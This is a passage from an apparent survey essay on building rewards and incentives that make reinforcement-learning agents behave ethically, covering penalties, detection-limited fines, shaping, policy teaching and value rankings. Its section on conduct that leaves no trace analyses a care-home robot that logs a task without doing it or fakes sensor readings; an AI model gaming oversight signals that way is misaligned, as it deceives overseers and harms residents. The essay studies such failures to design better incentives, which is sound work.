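A fixed penalty for any breach solves the problem. If RN is −1 whenever x is above 0, a breach brings a net reward of √x − w, which is negative for every x once w is above 1. Rodríguez Soto's way of translating norms into rewards already has this form, because the penalty depends on how many norms the agent breaks and not on how far it breaks them. But a robot that does find a breach worthwhile, perhaps because the designer underestimated the gain, has no reason to keep it small. The designer can give it one by combining both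 kinds of penalty. With a fixed penalty of 0.3 plus a penalty of x, the highest net reward from any breach is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the robot obeys the limit. If it ever does break the limit, a larger breach still brings a larger penalty.

It might be better to keep the proportional penalty for a speed limit. A robot with a weight of 100 exceeds the limit by an amount that nobody would notice, so insisting on x = 0 would do more to preserve the guarantee than to protect residents. This argument is less convincing when even a small breach is serious, such as leaking part of somebody's medical record.

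With infinitely many states, there may be no fixed penalty that is large enough. If visitors can offer the robot bribes of any size, every finite weight is too small for some bribe.

### The case against linear weighting

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, point out that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all involve several factors that may conflict. They object to combining these factors with a linear weighting because what the agent learns then depends heavily on the relative scale of the individual rewards. In the litter game, if the reward for arriving doubles from 20 to 40 and the ethical weight stays at 0.71, the threshold rises to 1.3 and the agent stops using the bin.

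Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that scale matters, especially when the agent must fulfil the ethical objective completely. They give the example of a robot sent to buy something, which should never decide to steal it. They reply that the weighting must then provably give priority to ethical behaviour. Calculating the weight from the actual rewards achieves this, as long as the designer knows R0 and recalculates the weight whenever R0 changes. An agent built to put ethics first wouldn't need this recalculation, but the designer would have to control how the agent makes decisions.

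Another limitation is that no weight can select a policy that isn't on the hull. Suppose a robot can ignore the litter in a park, clear half of it or clear all of it, with these values:

| Policy | V0 | V_E | Total at w = 0.9 | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clear half | 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Clear all | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

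Clearing half is never best, because the robot gives up 6 in individual reward to clear the first half, including the trip to the park, and only 4 more to clear the second. Any weight that makes the first half worthwhile therefore makes the second half worthwhile too. The theorem still holds, since the ethical-optimal policy, which here is to clear everything, always lies at the end of the hull. But the gap matters to a designer who thinks that clearing half is good enough and wants the robot to do its other work as well, because gradually raising the weight takes the robot straight from clearing nothing to clearing everything.

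If only averages matter, though, the robot can do better than clearing half by tossing a coin each morning and clearing either everything or nothing, which averages 5 on both objectives. The people who use the park may still prefer it half clean every day. So this objection depends on whether good conduct on one day can make up for bad conduct on another.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that it can't, because an agent's good behaviour in one episode doesn't help someone harmed in the episode before. They name the 2021 method as an example of linear weighting, which lets good episodes offset bad ones.

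This objection doesn't apply when the best attainable V_N is 0. An agent that attains it has zero probability of breaking a norm, so there are no bad episodes to offset. The objection does apply when some breaches are unavoidable. Ignoring discounting, a robot that breaks one norm every night has the same V_N as one that breaks ten norms every tenth night, so no weight can favour one over the other.

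Singh and colleagues tested the difference in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. Each kill counted as a violation and carried a penalty of 10 before weighting. They compared several kinds of agent, including:

- agents with a fixed linear weight, from 0.1 to 10
- agents whose penalty adjusted during training until the average number of violations met a limit
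- agents with a *per-episode rule*, under which the game score counted only while that episode's violations stayed within a budget

An agent with no ethical penalty scored 37 and killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes. For agents with similar scores, the results were:

| Agent | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
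| Per-episode rule, budget of one kill | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The bottom row makes linear weighting look worse than it is. That agent also scored a point more and averaged nearly twice as many violations per step, so it would probably have had worse episodes anyway. A weight of 0.1 deducts 1 point per kill, while Singh and colleagues estimate that an extra kill gained the agent about 2.5 points. By the reasoning behind the theorem, that weight was too small. With the strictest weights, violations were close to zero and the agents scored about 31, the same as the strictest agents with a per-episode rule.

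The agent with a limit on the average is a fairer comparison, because its score and average violation rate were close to those of the per-episode agent. The difference between these two agents was real but small in that test, and much larger in another that limited how much wood they were allowed to harvest. At equal scores, the per-episode agent went more than one unit over the limit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on the average. However, one training run in the wood test collapsed, and there were only three runs for each setting.

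The per-episode rule still works through a single reward. At each step, the agent receives the change in the value of its running totals for the episode, and it can observe those totals. An agent that saw the same totals but had a linear weight did not get the same improvement, so the improvement came from the rule and not from the extra information. A designer can therefore keep an ordinary learner and add the running totals to the state, much as with the promise to Ada. But the rewards from each step add up exactly to the value of the whole episode only when there is no discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Singh and colleagues mostly used, the agent did about 3 points worse in the test with the creatures because of this mismatch.

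## Working with limited incentives and conduct the designer cannot see

The theorem behind the ethical weight assumes that the designer can make the weight as large as necessary and that RN and RE depend on everything the agent does. Both assumptions are doubtful when somebody else owns the agent, because fines usually have a maximum and inspectors see only part of what the agent does.

A limited incentive can still achieve part of the aim. In the litter game, if no payment or fine can exceed 5, the designer can stop the agent from hitting people but can't make it use the bin, which takes an incentive of more than 7.

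### Capped fines and the chance of detection

Suppose a breach gains the agent 5 in individual reward, the largest possible fine is 20, and the designer detects each breach with probability p. The expected fine is 20p, so it deters the agent only if p is above 25%. For a gain g and a largest fine F, the condition is

pF > g, or p > g/F

If g is larger than F, even certain detection isn't enough.

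The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. Offenders then have the same basic motivation as other people but face different costs and benefits. This assumption describes a reward-maximising agent exactly, though it may be too simple for people.

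The 25% threshold assumes that the agent keeps its gain when caught. A version of the model on the legal reference site FindLaw assumes instead that a convicted offender loses the gain. The agent's expected return from a breach is then (1 − p)g − pF, so p only has to exceed g/(g + F), which is 20% here. This lower threshold could apply to a trading program that has to hand back its profit, but not to a robot that speeds down a corridor, because the robot keeps the time it saved.

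Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that raising the probability of conviction deters more than raising the punishment. For an agent that maximises expected reward and keeps its gain when caught, doubling either one has the same effect. If the agent loses its gain when caught, doubling the detection rate deters slightly more. For example, with a gain of 5, a fine of 20 and a 10% chance of detection, a breach is worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Doubling the fine reduces this to 0.5, and doubling the detection rate reduces it to 0.

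Several practical details raise the threshold (assuming again that the agent keeps its gain):

- *False alarms.* If the designer also fines a compliant agent with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > g. With q = 5%, p must exceed 30%.
- *Delay.* With γ = 0.9, a fine of 20 that arrives five steps after the breach is worth 11.8 to the agent, so p must exceed 42%. After 14 steps it is worth 4.6, which is less than the gain.
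- *A limit on total fines.* If the robot has five chances to breach in a shift and the designer can deduct at most 20 per shift, breaching every time gains 25 and costs at most 20, however the designer divides up the fines.

The condition must also hold in each state the agent can distinguish. Suppose a camera records the corridor half the time, and a light shows when it is on. The average detection rate is 50%, but the robot can speed undetected whenever the light is off. Hiding the light from the robot would solve the problem without more surveillance.

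### Conduct that leaves no trace

Call anything that an incentive can depend on a *signal*, such as a camera image, a log entry or a complaint. If ethical and unethical conduct produce the same signals, there is a small impossibility result:

*Suppose that, from some starting state, an ethical policy π and an unethical policy ρ give every sequence of signals the same probability, and ρ earns more individual reward. Then no incentive based on those signals makes π optimal.*

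The proof takes three steps:

1. The total incentive depends only on the sequence of signals, so its expected value is the same number c under both policies.
2. The agent's expected totals are therefore V0_π + c and V0_ρ + c.
3. The difference is V0_ρ − V0_π, which is positive whatever c is.

If every ethical-optimal policy has a rival like this, the designer cannot create an ethical environment with those signals. If the two policies earn equal individual reward, they tie from that state, so the designer still cannot rely on ethical behaviour.

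Suppose the care-home robot should turn Ben in bed at two in the morning to prevent bedsores, and then record that it did. Turning him reduces the robot's individual reward by 3, and the designer sees only the record.

| Bonus for the record | Turns Ben and records it | Only records it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 997 | 1,000 |

A more accurate signal reduces the bonus needed. Suppose a pressure mat registers movement on 90% of the nights when the robot turns Ben and on 20% of the nights when it doesn't, because he sometimes moves by himself. A bonus B for registered movement then gives the robot an extra 0.7B on average for turning him, so any B above 4.3 is enough. With a poorer mat, whose rates were 21% and 20%, the bonus would have to exceed 300.

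Capped incentives and hidden conduct together limit what the designer can deter. Let L be the difference between the largest and smallest total incentive the designer can give, and let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of signal sequences. The incentive can change the difference in the agent's expected payoff between the two policies by at most L × d, so it cannot deter a gain larger than that. With a fine F and detection probability p, L × d is pF.

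The designer must also consider new ways the robot could imitate good conduct. If it can shake the mattress at a cost of 1, it can produce the same readings as turning Ben and save 2, so the impossibility result applies again. Having a nurse check on Ben would be more useful than a larger bonus.

Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, claims that embedding ethical rewards can create "non-manipulable" environments, in which anybody who trains an agent will get an aligned one. The paper assumes that these rewards can be given a large enough weight. They must also respond to all the relevant conduct, which is plausible inside a simulator, where the software records every state and action, but much less plausible when an agent keeps learning in a building with a few cameras.

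### Added rewards that cannot change the best policy

An agent's owner might accept added rewards that speed up learning but refuse any that could change which policy is best. *Potential-based shaping* meets this requirement. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this always preserves the set of optimal policies, a result that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends. Adding up the shaping rewards along any path shows why:

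[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the potentials cancel except the starting state's, which is the same for every policy. If the agent's best policy was unethical before, it still is afterwards, however large the potentials are.

In the litter game, suppose the designer gives a potential of 20 to states where the litter is in the bin and 0 to all others, including the end of the episode. With γ = 0.7, binning the litter earns an immediate reward of 14. When the agent arrives at its destination one step later, the potential returns to 0 and the agent loses 20. Discounted to the time of binning, that loss is 14, so the net incentive is zero. If the designer removed the later deduction, the agent would use the bin, because 14 is above the threshold of 7, but the reward would no longer be potential-based.

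The cancellation has the advantage that an agent cannot profit from dropping litter and binning it again, because dropping it loses the potential that binning it gained. Shaping is therefore useful for guiding an agent towards an ethical policy that is already its best one. The limitation remains when there are several agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping does not change the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

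### Teaching a policy on a budget

*Policy teaching* is the problem of how an interested party can change an agent's behaviour by making limited changes to the agent's reward. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) let the interested party add rewards to states but not punish. They limit both the reward it can add to each state and the expected discounted total of the rewards it adds.

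If the designer has a specific policy in mind, it is easy to find the smallest payments that induce it. In their workshop paper on environment design, Zhang and Parkes do this with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The program requires the target policy to beat the alternatives by a small margin, and it has no solution if the budget is too low.

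Even with an unlimited budget, rewards that attach only to states, as on the two-by-two grid that Rabinovich and colleagues used, can't produce every policy. If there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other, no such reward makes "always stay" strictly best, because each state would have to be worth more than the other.

The problem becomes much harder if the designer wants the best behaviour that the budget can buy. Zhang and Parkes prove that this is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof turns the knapsack problem, in which somebody packs the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit, into a policy-teaching problem. Suppose a robot has three tempting breaches and the designer has a budget of 10:

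| Breach | Payment needed to prevent it | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a fire door | 6 | 10 |
| Waking Ada | 5 | 8 |
| Leaving the floor wet | 5 | 7 |

Keeping the fire door clear prevents the most harm per unit of payment, but it leaves only 4 in the budget, which isn't enough to prevent either of the other breaches. Preventing those two instead uses the whole budget and avoids 15 units of harm. With three breaches there are only eight combinations to check, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵.

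A designer who wants an ethical environment therefore starts by using the linear program to check whether the incentive budget is large enough to make the ethical-optimal policy the agent's best one. This problem is easy because the target is definite. If the budget is too small, the designer has the harder problem of deciding which ethical failings to tolerate.

Zhang and Parkes tested their method on a simulated child who is walking home from school but would rather stay in the park. They set the budget so that the parents could usually get the child to come home after visiting the park, but rarely to come straight home. Finding the best incentives within the budget took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20 states, and the time appeared to grow exponentially.

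Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, let the designer accept any policy that avoids certain forbidden actions in the states it reaches. This fits ethical environments well because, when an ethical policy exists, the designer can forbid every action that isn't best for RN + RE. Under the new reward, every nearly optimal deterministic policy must avoid the forbidden actions. The designer trades off the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the original reward, against how well the agent still does on the original reward.

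If actions don't affect which state comes next, the designer can solve each state separately. Suppose a forbidden action earns 5, the only permitted action earns 0, and the designer needs the permitted action to earn 1 more than the forbidden one. The smallest change lowers the forbidden reward to 2 and raises the permitted one to 3, and its size is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. Using a penalty alone would require a change of 6.

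When actions do affect later states, the problem is NP-hard even to approximate. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can in general get within a factor of roughly √(number of states × number of actions) of the lowest cost. For 100 states and four actions, that factor is about 20. It is still manageable to produce one chosen policy, at least approximately, but the designer might be able to produce another acceptable policy at a much lower cost.

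Their algorithm starts from the permitted policy that does best on the original reward, then forbids one of its actions at a time and checks whether the replacement is better overall. In one experiment, an agent would have crossed grass that the designer wanted to protect. The best permitted policy took another path to the same goal and scored 9.46 on a combined measure of incentives needed and performance lost (lower is better). The algorithm instead steered the agent to a different goal, which earned less reward but needed smaller incentives, and scored 7.92. In the terms used for ethical environments, such a policy can be ethical without being ethical-optimal, because it reduces the incentives needed at the expense of the agent's reward.

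In another experiment, a simpler method kept the agent away from a cliff by making it go back and forth between two squares. The agent obeyed the rule but never reached its goal. The algorithm found a safe route to the goal. So far, the algorithm works only in environments small enough to store as a table.

The cost of an incentive depends on how the designer measures it. A fine of 1,000 that deters every breach costs nothing if the designer counts expected payments, because the agent never pays it. Under Banihashem and colleagues' measure, it costs at least 1,000. That measure suits a designer who wants to change the original reward as little as possible, but it would make little sense for a regulator.

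### When the designer does not know the agent's objective

The calculations so far require the designer to know R0. If the designer knows only that R0 lies within a range of width D, the bonus of more than D/(1 − γ) from the earlier proof still works, provided the designer can offer a bonus that large and observe every act. Not knowing R0 therefore matters most when incentives are limited.

Observing the agent may not reveal how large an incentive it needs. If a robot always speeds when there is no fine, the designer learns that the robot benefits from speeding, but not whether the gain is 5 or 500. Zhang and Parkes compare this with offering a car buyer a five-dollar discount, which is too small even if the seller is right about which car the buyer prefers.

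Some ambiguity about R0 is harmless. The designer cannot tell from behaviour whether R0 already contains a potential-based shaping term, but the same incentives work either way because that term doesn't change the differences in value between policies.

Zhang and Parkes deal with the harmful kind by experimenting with incentives:

1. Guess a reward function that would explain the behaviour so far.
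2. Offer incentives that would produce the target policy if the guess were right.
3. If the agent does something else, rule out every reward function that conflicts with its response, and guess again.

Suppose the designer detects every breach but knows only that a breach gains the agent between 0 and 16. If the agent breaches despite a fine of 8, the gain is at least 8. If it then obeys under a fine of 12, the designer has found a fine that works without knowing the exact gain.

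Zhang and Parkes prove that, with well-chosen guesses, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the size of the space of possible rewards. The guarantee can still be weak, since their formula allows about 330 rounds for 20 states, rewards of up to 10, a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.9. But the method averaged only around ten rounds in a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to cases where the designer observes only part of the agent's policy or cares about only part of it.

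But every failed guess means that the agent misbehaved. That is acceptable when a child goes to the park but not when a robot leaves a resident to fall. When a breach would be serious, the designer should start with the largest available incentive, even though it may be more than necessary.

The method also assumes that the agent ignores how its response to the current incentive will affect later offers. Suppose the designer offers 3 a month for good conduct and adds 3 after each month of misbehaviour. An agent that gains 5 a month from misbehaving should accept 6 if it considers only the current month. If it looks ahead, it may hold out for 12, which would raise its net benefit from behaving well from 1 a month to 7. Zhang and Parkes say that a simple teaching rule can still produce the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the policy is affordable.

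## Handling several moral values at once

A self-driving car should be safe and comfortable, but the smoothest route may pass the most pedestrians, so there may be no policy that is both safest and most comfortable. A designer with several moral values therefore has to decide which matter more.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of ethical weights to several moral values at once. The theorem, algorithm and measurements described here come from its 2023 workshop version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*.

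### Values in order of priority

A *value system* is a finite set of moral values with a ranking of them. Each value has its own reward, which is positive for praiseworthy acts, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for neutral ones. The ranking also includes the agent's individual objective as a value called "achievement", which can have any rank except first.

An ethical policy is now one that comes first in *lexicographic order*. The designer compares policies on the highest-ranked moral value and uses the next value only to break ties.

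This definition makes the existence condition unnecessary. In a finite environment, the designer can delete every action that isn't best for the top value, then every remaining action that isn't best for the second, and so on. At least one policy always remains. In the boat example, an agent that ranks rescues above norms takes the boat, but one that ranks norms above rescues stays on the bank no matter how many people are in the water.

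The rule about achievement is also too weak to enforce the principle that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give for it, that the end doesn't justify the means. Their definition accepts a system that ranks safety first, achievement second and honesty third. Under that ranking, the "ethical" policy would be to lie whenever lying was safe and helped the agent even slightly.

### Turning a ranking into weights

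Suppose a car has three available policies, and the designer ranks safety first, comfort second and the individual objective third. The last two columns give each policy's weighted total, with the weights in the same order:

| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Individual | Weights 0, 7, 1 | Weights 46, 7, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 38 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 9 | 37 | 37 |
| C | −1 | 9 | 20 | 83 | 37 |

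A should win, because it ties with B on safety and beats it on comfort, while C is less safe than either. The designer keeps the individual weight at 1 and works upwards:

1. A has 1 more comfort than B and 6 less individual reward, so it beats B when the comfort weight is above 6. The designer chooses 7.
2. Comfort and individual reward now add up to 38 for A and 83 for C. Since C is one unit less safe, A beats it when the safety weight is above 83 − 38 = 45.

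The designer has to settle the comfort weight first because the safety weight must be above 4w + 17, where w is the comfort weight. Suppose the designer sets the safety weight to 46, and somebody raises the comfort weight from 7 to 8 after passengers complain about the ride. The totals are then 43 for A, 41 for B and 46 for C, so the car switches to C, the unsafe policy.

The theorem is that in any finite environment, and for any ranking of the values, there are positive weights under which every optimal policy is ethical. The proof repeats the argument for a single ethical weight. With two values, that argument shows that some weight is large enough to give the top value priority. With three, the designer first combines the lower two into one reward, then applies the argument again to that reward and the top value. Each further value requires one more repetition.

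A weighted sum can put the right policy first, but it can't in general reproduce the whole lexicographic ranking, as the example of the robot fetching bandages showed. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore overstate this result when they introduce it by saying that a weighted sum can express any lexicographic ordering.

A strict ranking can also be a bad description of what people want. Every car trip carries a small risk, so if safety comes first, the ethical policy is to stay parked, even when the risk is tiny and the passenger urgently needs to get to hospital. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) represents a value system by weights instead of a ranking, so a large gain on one value can make up for a small loss on another. The designer then has to justify the exact weights.

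### The driving example

The car in the experiment crosses a small grid to reach its destination, moving up, left or right by zero, one or two cells per step. It gets a reward of 14 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It also gets −10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and −10 on comfort for driving over a bump. Pedestrians choose at random between two crossings and sometimes pause, so the car can't predict exactly where they will be.

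The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the policies that are optimal for some set of positive weights (the part of the convex hull that matters here).
2. Sort them by the ranking and take the first one.
3. Use a linear program to find weights under which this policy beats all the others by a small margin from the starting states, with the individual weight fixed at 1.

The first step found 14 policies. When safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third, the ethical policy scores 0 on safety, 0 on comfort and 6 on achievement. The best policy for achievement alone scores −7.5 on safety, −20 on comfort and 10 on achievement. The algorithm returned weights of 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, and a Q-learning agent trained with them learned the ethical policy.

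Safety has the smaller weight even though it ranks higher, because each weight has to match how much the agent could gain by violating that value. The weights therefore don't show how the values rank.

These may not be the smallest weights that work, though the designers wanted the smallest. Their linear program minimises the ethical policy's weighted total, which is 6 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.55 × 0 = 6. The total is 6 for any weights on comfort and safety, so minimising it does not favour small weights. If some harm were unavoidable and the ethical policy scored −1 on safety, raising the safety weight would lower the total without limit, and the program would have no solution. Minimising the sum of the weights would avoid both problems.

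### The cost of adding values

To measure the computing cost, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used an artificial grid with one dimension for each value, where moving along a dimension costs the agent something on that value. They tried two to nine values and two to nine cells per side, with ten runs of each of the 64 combinations. Half of the combinations took at most 10 seconds, and 13 exceeded 10 hours. With seven cells per side, the average times were:

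| Values | States | Time | Time per 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 5.9 seconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 21 seconds |

The total time overstates how much computing time extra values need, because each one also multiplies the number of states by seven. In a real environment, considering comfort as well as safety might add no states. But the last column still rises almost ninefold from four values to seven.

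With seven values, sorting the policies and finding the weights took only about a hundredth of a second of this time. Once the designer has the list of policies, trying a different ranking takes almost no extra time.

As with a single ethical weight, a designer who is sure of the ranking can probably avoid computing the list, here by setting the weights one at a time. The weights may be larger than necessary, but each calculation involves only one reward.

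### Whose ranking it should be

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from a value system that a society already shares. Suppose instead that three groups in the care home rank the robot's values differently:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Privacy | Independence | Safety |
| Families | Safety | Privacy | Independence |
| Staff | Independence | Safety | Privacy |

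Two of the three groups rank privacy above independence, two rank independence above safety, and two rank safety above privacy. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, so the designer has no top value to start from.

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, shows that a cleverer voting rule won't fully solve this problem. With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure for combining individual rankings meets all of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out:

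- *Unrestricted domain:* the procedure can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the collective comparison of two options depends only on how individuals compare those two.

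The theorem concerns procedures that have to work for every possible combination of opinions, so it doesn't show that the groups in this care home can't agree on a ranking. If all three put safety first, the designer can start from that agreement.

One solution is to drop the first condition. Suppose the groups are choosing a corridor speed of 2, 4 or 6 km/h, and everybody likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, and the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces a ranking (at least with an odd number of voters). Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that a circle like the one in the care home can't come from single-peaked preferences. Privacy, independence and safety don't have a natural order as speeds do, so this solution is more likely to help with choosing a specific setting than with ranking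 values.

People can also disagree about values and still want the same policy. Among the three policies for the car, C is best for anybody who puts comfort first, whichever value they put second. Trying out rankings takes little effort, so the designer could compute the best policy for each ranking and ask people about the policies.

Another option is to let people score each value by how strongly they feel about it. If residents care a great deal about privacy and the other groups have only weak preferences, adding up the scores would put privacy first. This requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which individual rankings don't reveal.

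### Eckersley's case against fixed utility functions

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) sets Arrow's theorem aside. Eckersley thinks the theorem results from two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: nobody can compare different people's preferences, and people need an incentive to report their preferences honestly. The theorem does depend on the first constraint, but none of its conditions concerns honesty.

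His own argument uses population ethics, which asks whether one population is better than another when they differ in size and welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles can't all be true. The simplest of the theorems that Eckersley presents has four conditions, and three of them lead step by step from a small, happy population to a huge one with poor lives. Suppose that 100 is a very high level of welfare, that 3 or less is very low, and that 10,000 extra people are enough for the second step:

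| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 100 | | |
| 100 people at 101 and 10,000 at 1 | No worse | *Dominance addition:* making everybody better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse |
| 10,100 people at 2 | At least as good | *Inequality aversion:* if enough people are at the bottom, equality at a slightly higher level is at least as good |
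| 10,100 people at 3 | Better | *Egalitarian dominance:* an equal population is better than one of the same size if everybody in it is better off than everybody in the other |

The last row must therefore be better than the first. The fourth condition, *quality*, requires some population whose members all have the same very high welfare to be at least as good as any population with very low welfare. If the first row is that population, it is at least as good as the last row, which is a contradiction.

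A utility function gives every outcome a number and so always produces a ranking, which means it must break at least one of the conditions. Learning the function from human supervisors doesn't help, according to Eckersley, because their choices will contain the same conflicts. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the unwelcome conclusions into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept. He concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a fixed utility function and should be uncertain about which outcomes are better.

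He proves that a little uncertainty isn't enough. If an agent declines to compare some pairs of outcomes, it must leave at least two of the steps in the circle open, because if it left only one open, the others would settle it. If the agent instead assigns probabilities to different rankings, the conditions' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, because every ranking breaks at least one condition. So in a circle of n conditions, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. For the four conditions above, that is at least 25%.

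The theorem doesn't directly apply to most decisions in a care home, because the circle arises only when populations differ in size. It is more relevant to Eckersley's example of a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, which affects how long people live and how many children they have. He also expects similar conflicts between freedom, knowledge, fairness and other goals, but his theorems don't establish that.

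Uncertainty also doesn't remove the utility function by itself. If an agent is 70% sure of one utility function and 30% sure of another, and it maximises their weighted average, it is still maximising one fixed function, which also breaks one of the conditions. The uncertainty only matters if the agent acts on it in another way, such as asking a person whenever no option is ahead by a set margin, which is one of the rules he suggests.

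### Whether one language model can satisfy everybody

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no language model can be morally aligned with everybody. In their model, each group g judges every action a in every context c as acceptable, M_g(c, a) = 1, or unacceptable, M_g(c, a) = 0. A policy has *universal moral alignment* if it only ever takes actions that all groups accept:

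π(a | c) > 0 implies M_g(c, a) = 1, for every group g

They make three assumptions:

1. *Internal consistency.* Every group has a consistent moral framework, which in the formal version means only that each judgement is 0 or 1.
2. *Non-trivial disagreement.* In some context, one group accepts an action that another group rejects.
3. *Non-optional response.* The model can't satisfy the requirement by refusing to act. Formally, at least one group must accept each action that it takes.

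Their conclusion that no single policy can align with all groups, which they describe as straightforward to observe, doesn't follow from the formal assumptions. Suppose the care home asks a model to plan lunch for two groups. Both accept lentil soup, but only one accepts pork. All three assumptions hold, and a model that always chooses soup is universally aligned.

The proof needs a stronger second assumption, that in some context no action is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues seem to intend this, since they describe the groups' frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint in specific contexts". The conclusion then follows immediately, because the model must act in that context and at least one group will reject whatever it does.

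The third assumption also has a gap. If everyone finds it acceptable for the model to decline to answer, declining passes the formal test, even though the written version is supposed to exclude it. The first assumption is harmless, but it leaves out groups that are undecided or divided among themselves.

The stronger assumption is an empirical claim, but the paper reports no data of its own on moral disagreement and instead cites earlier work on how norms differ between cultures. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues similarly cite the World Values Survey as evidence that opinions about values differ between countries. Such evidence supports the second assumption as written, but people with different favourites may still tolerate the same option. A better survey would ask each group which answers to a given request it could accept. Habib and colleagues recommend collecting sets of acceptable options,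 because the usual method, asking people to pick the better of two answers, hides cases where both are fine.

I expect some requests to meet the stronger assumption, such as a demand for a yes or no on whether abortion is wrong. Many others won't, partly because the context can include who is asking. For example, a system can suggest different lunches to people who eat different food, and they will rarely object to each other's suggestions.

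A second result concerns groups that each accept only their own favourite action. Habib and colleagues claim that the welfare-maximising policy then chooses each of the N favourites equally often, and so sometimes does something unacceptable to each group. They attribute this to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If welfare is the sum of the groups' judgements, every favourite scores 1, so always choosing the first group's favourite produces as much welfare as the even split and satisfies that group completely. The even split is the only best policy if the aim is to maximise the expected score of the worst-off group.

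In the third result, groups can be partly satisfied. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score ε, and needs an average score of at least τ. Splitting evenly between the favourite actions of N groups gives each group an average of ε + (1 − ε)/N. With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, two groups average 0.6 and are satisfied, but three average 0.47 and aren't. A compromise that every group scored at 0.6 would satisfy any number of groups, but the assumption of sharp preferences excludes it.

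### Agents that are uncertain between moral theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) has the agent divide its belief among moral theories by giving each a *credence*, the probability that it is right. Each theory also assigns a score to each action. The simplest method multiplies the scores by the credences and adds them up, but this gives a theory more influence just because its scores are on a larger scale. The paper therefore uses voting, in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its scores.

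In *Nash voting*, each theory has the same budget of votes for an episode and a learned strategy for spending it, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. In *variance voting*, the agent rescales the theories' scores to the same typical spread, which rules out strategic voting.

They tested both methods on small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. With ten people on the main track, the scores are:

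| | Push the man | Divert to two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory (counts all harm) | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological theory (counts harm the agent causes) | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Variance voting, equal credences | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

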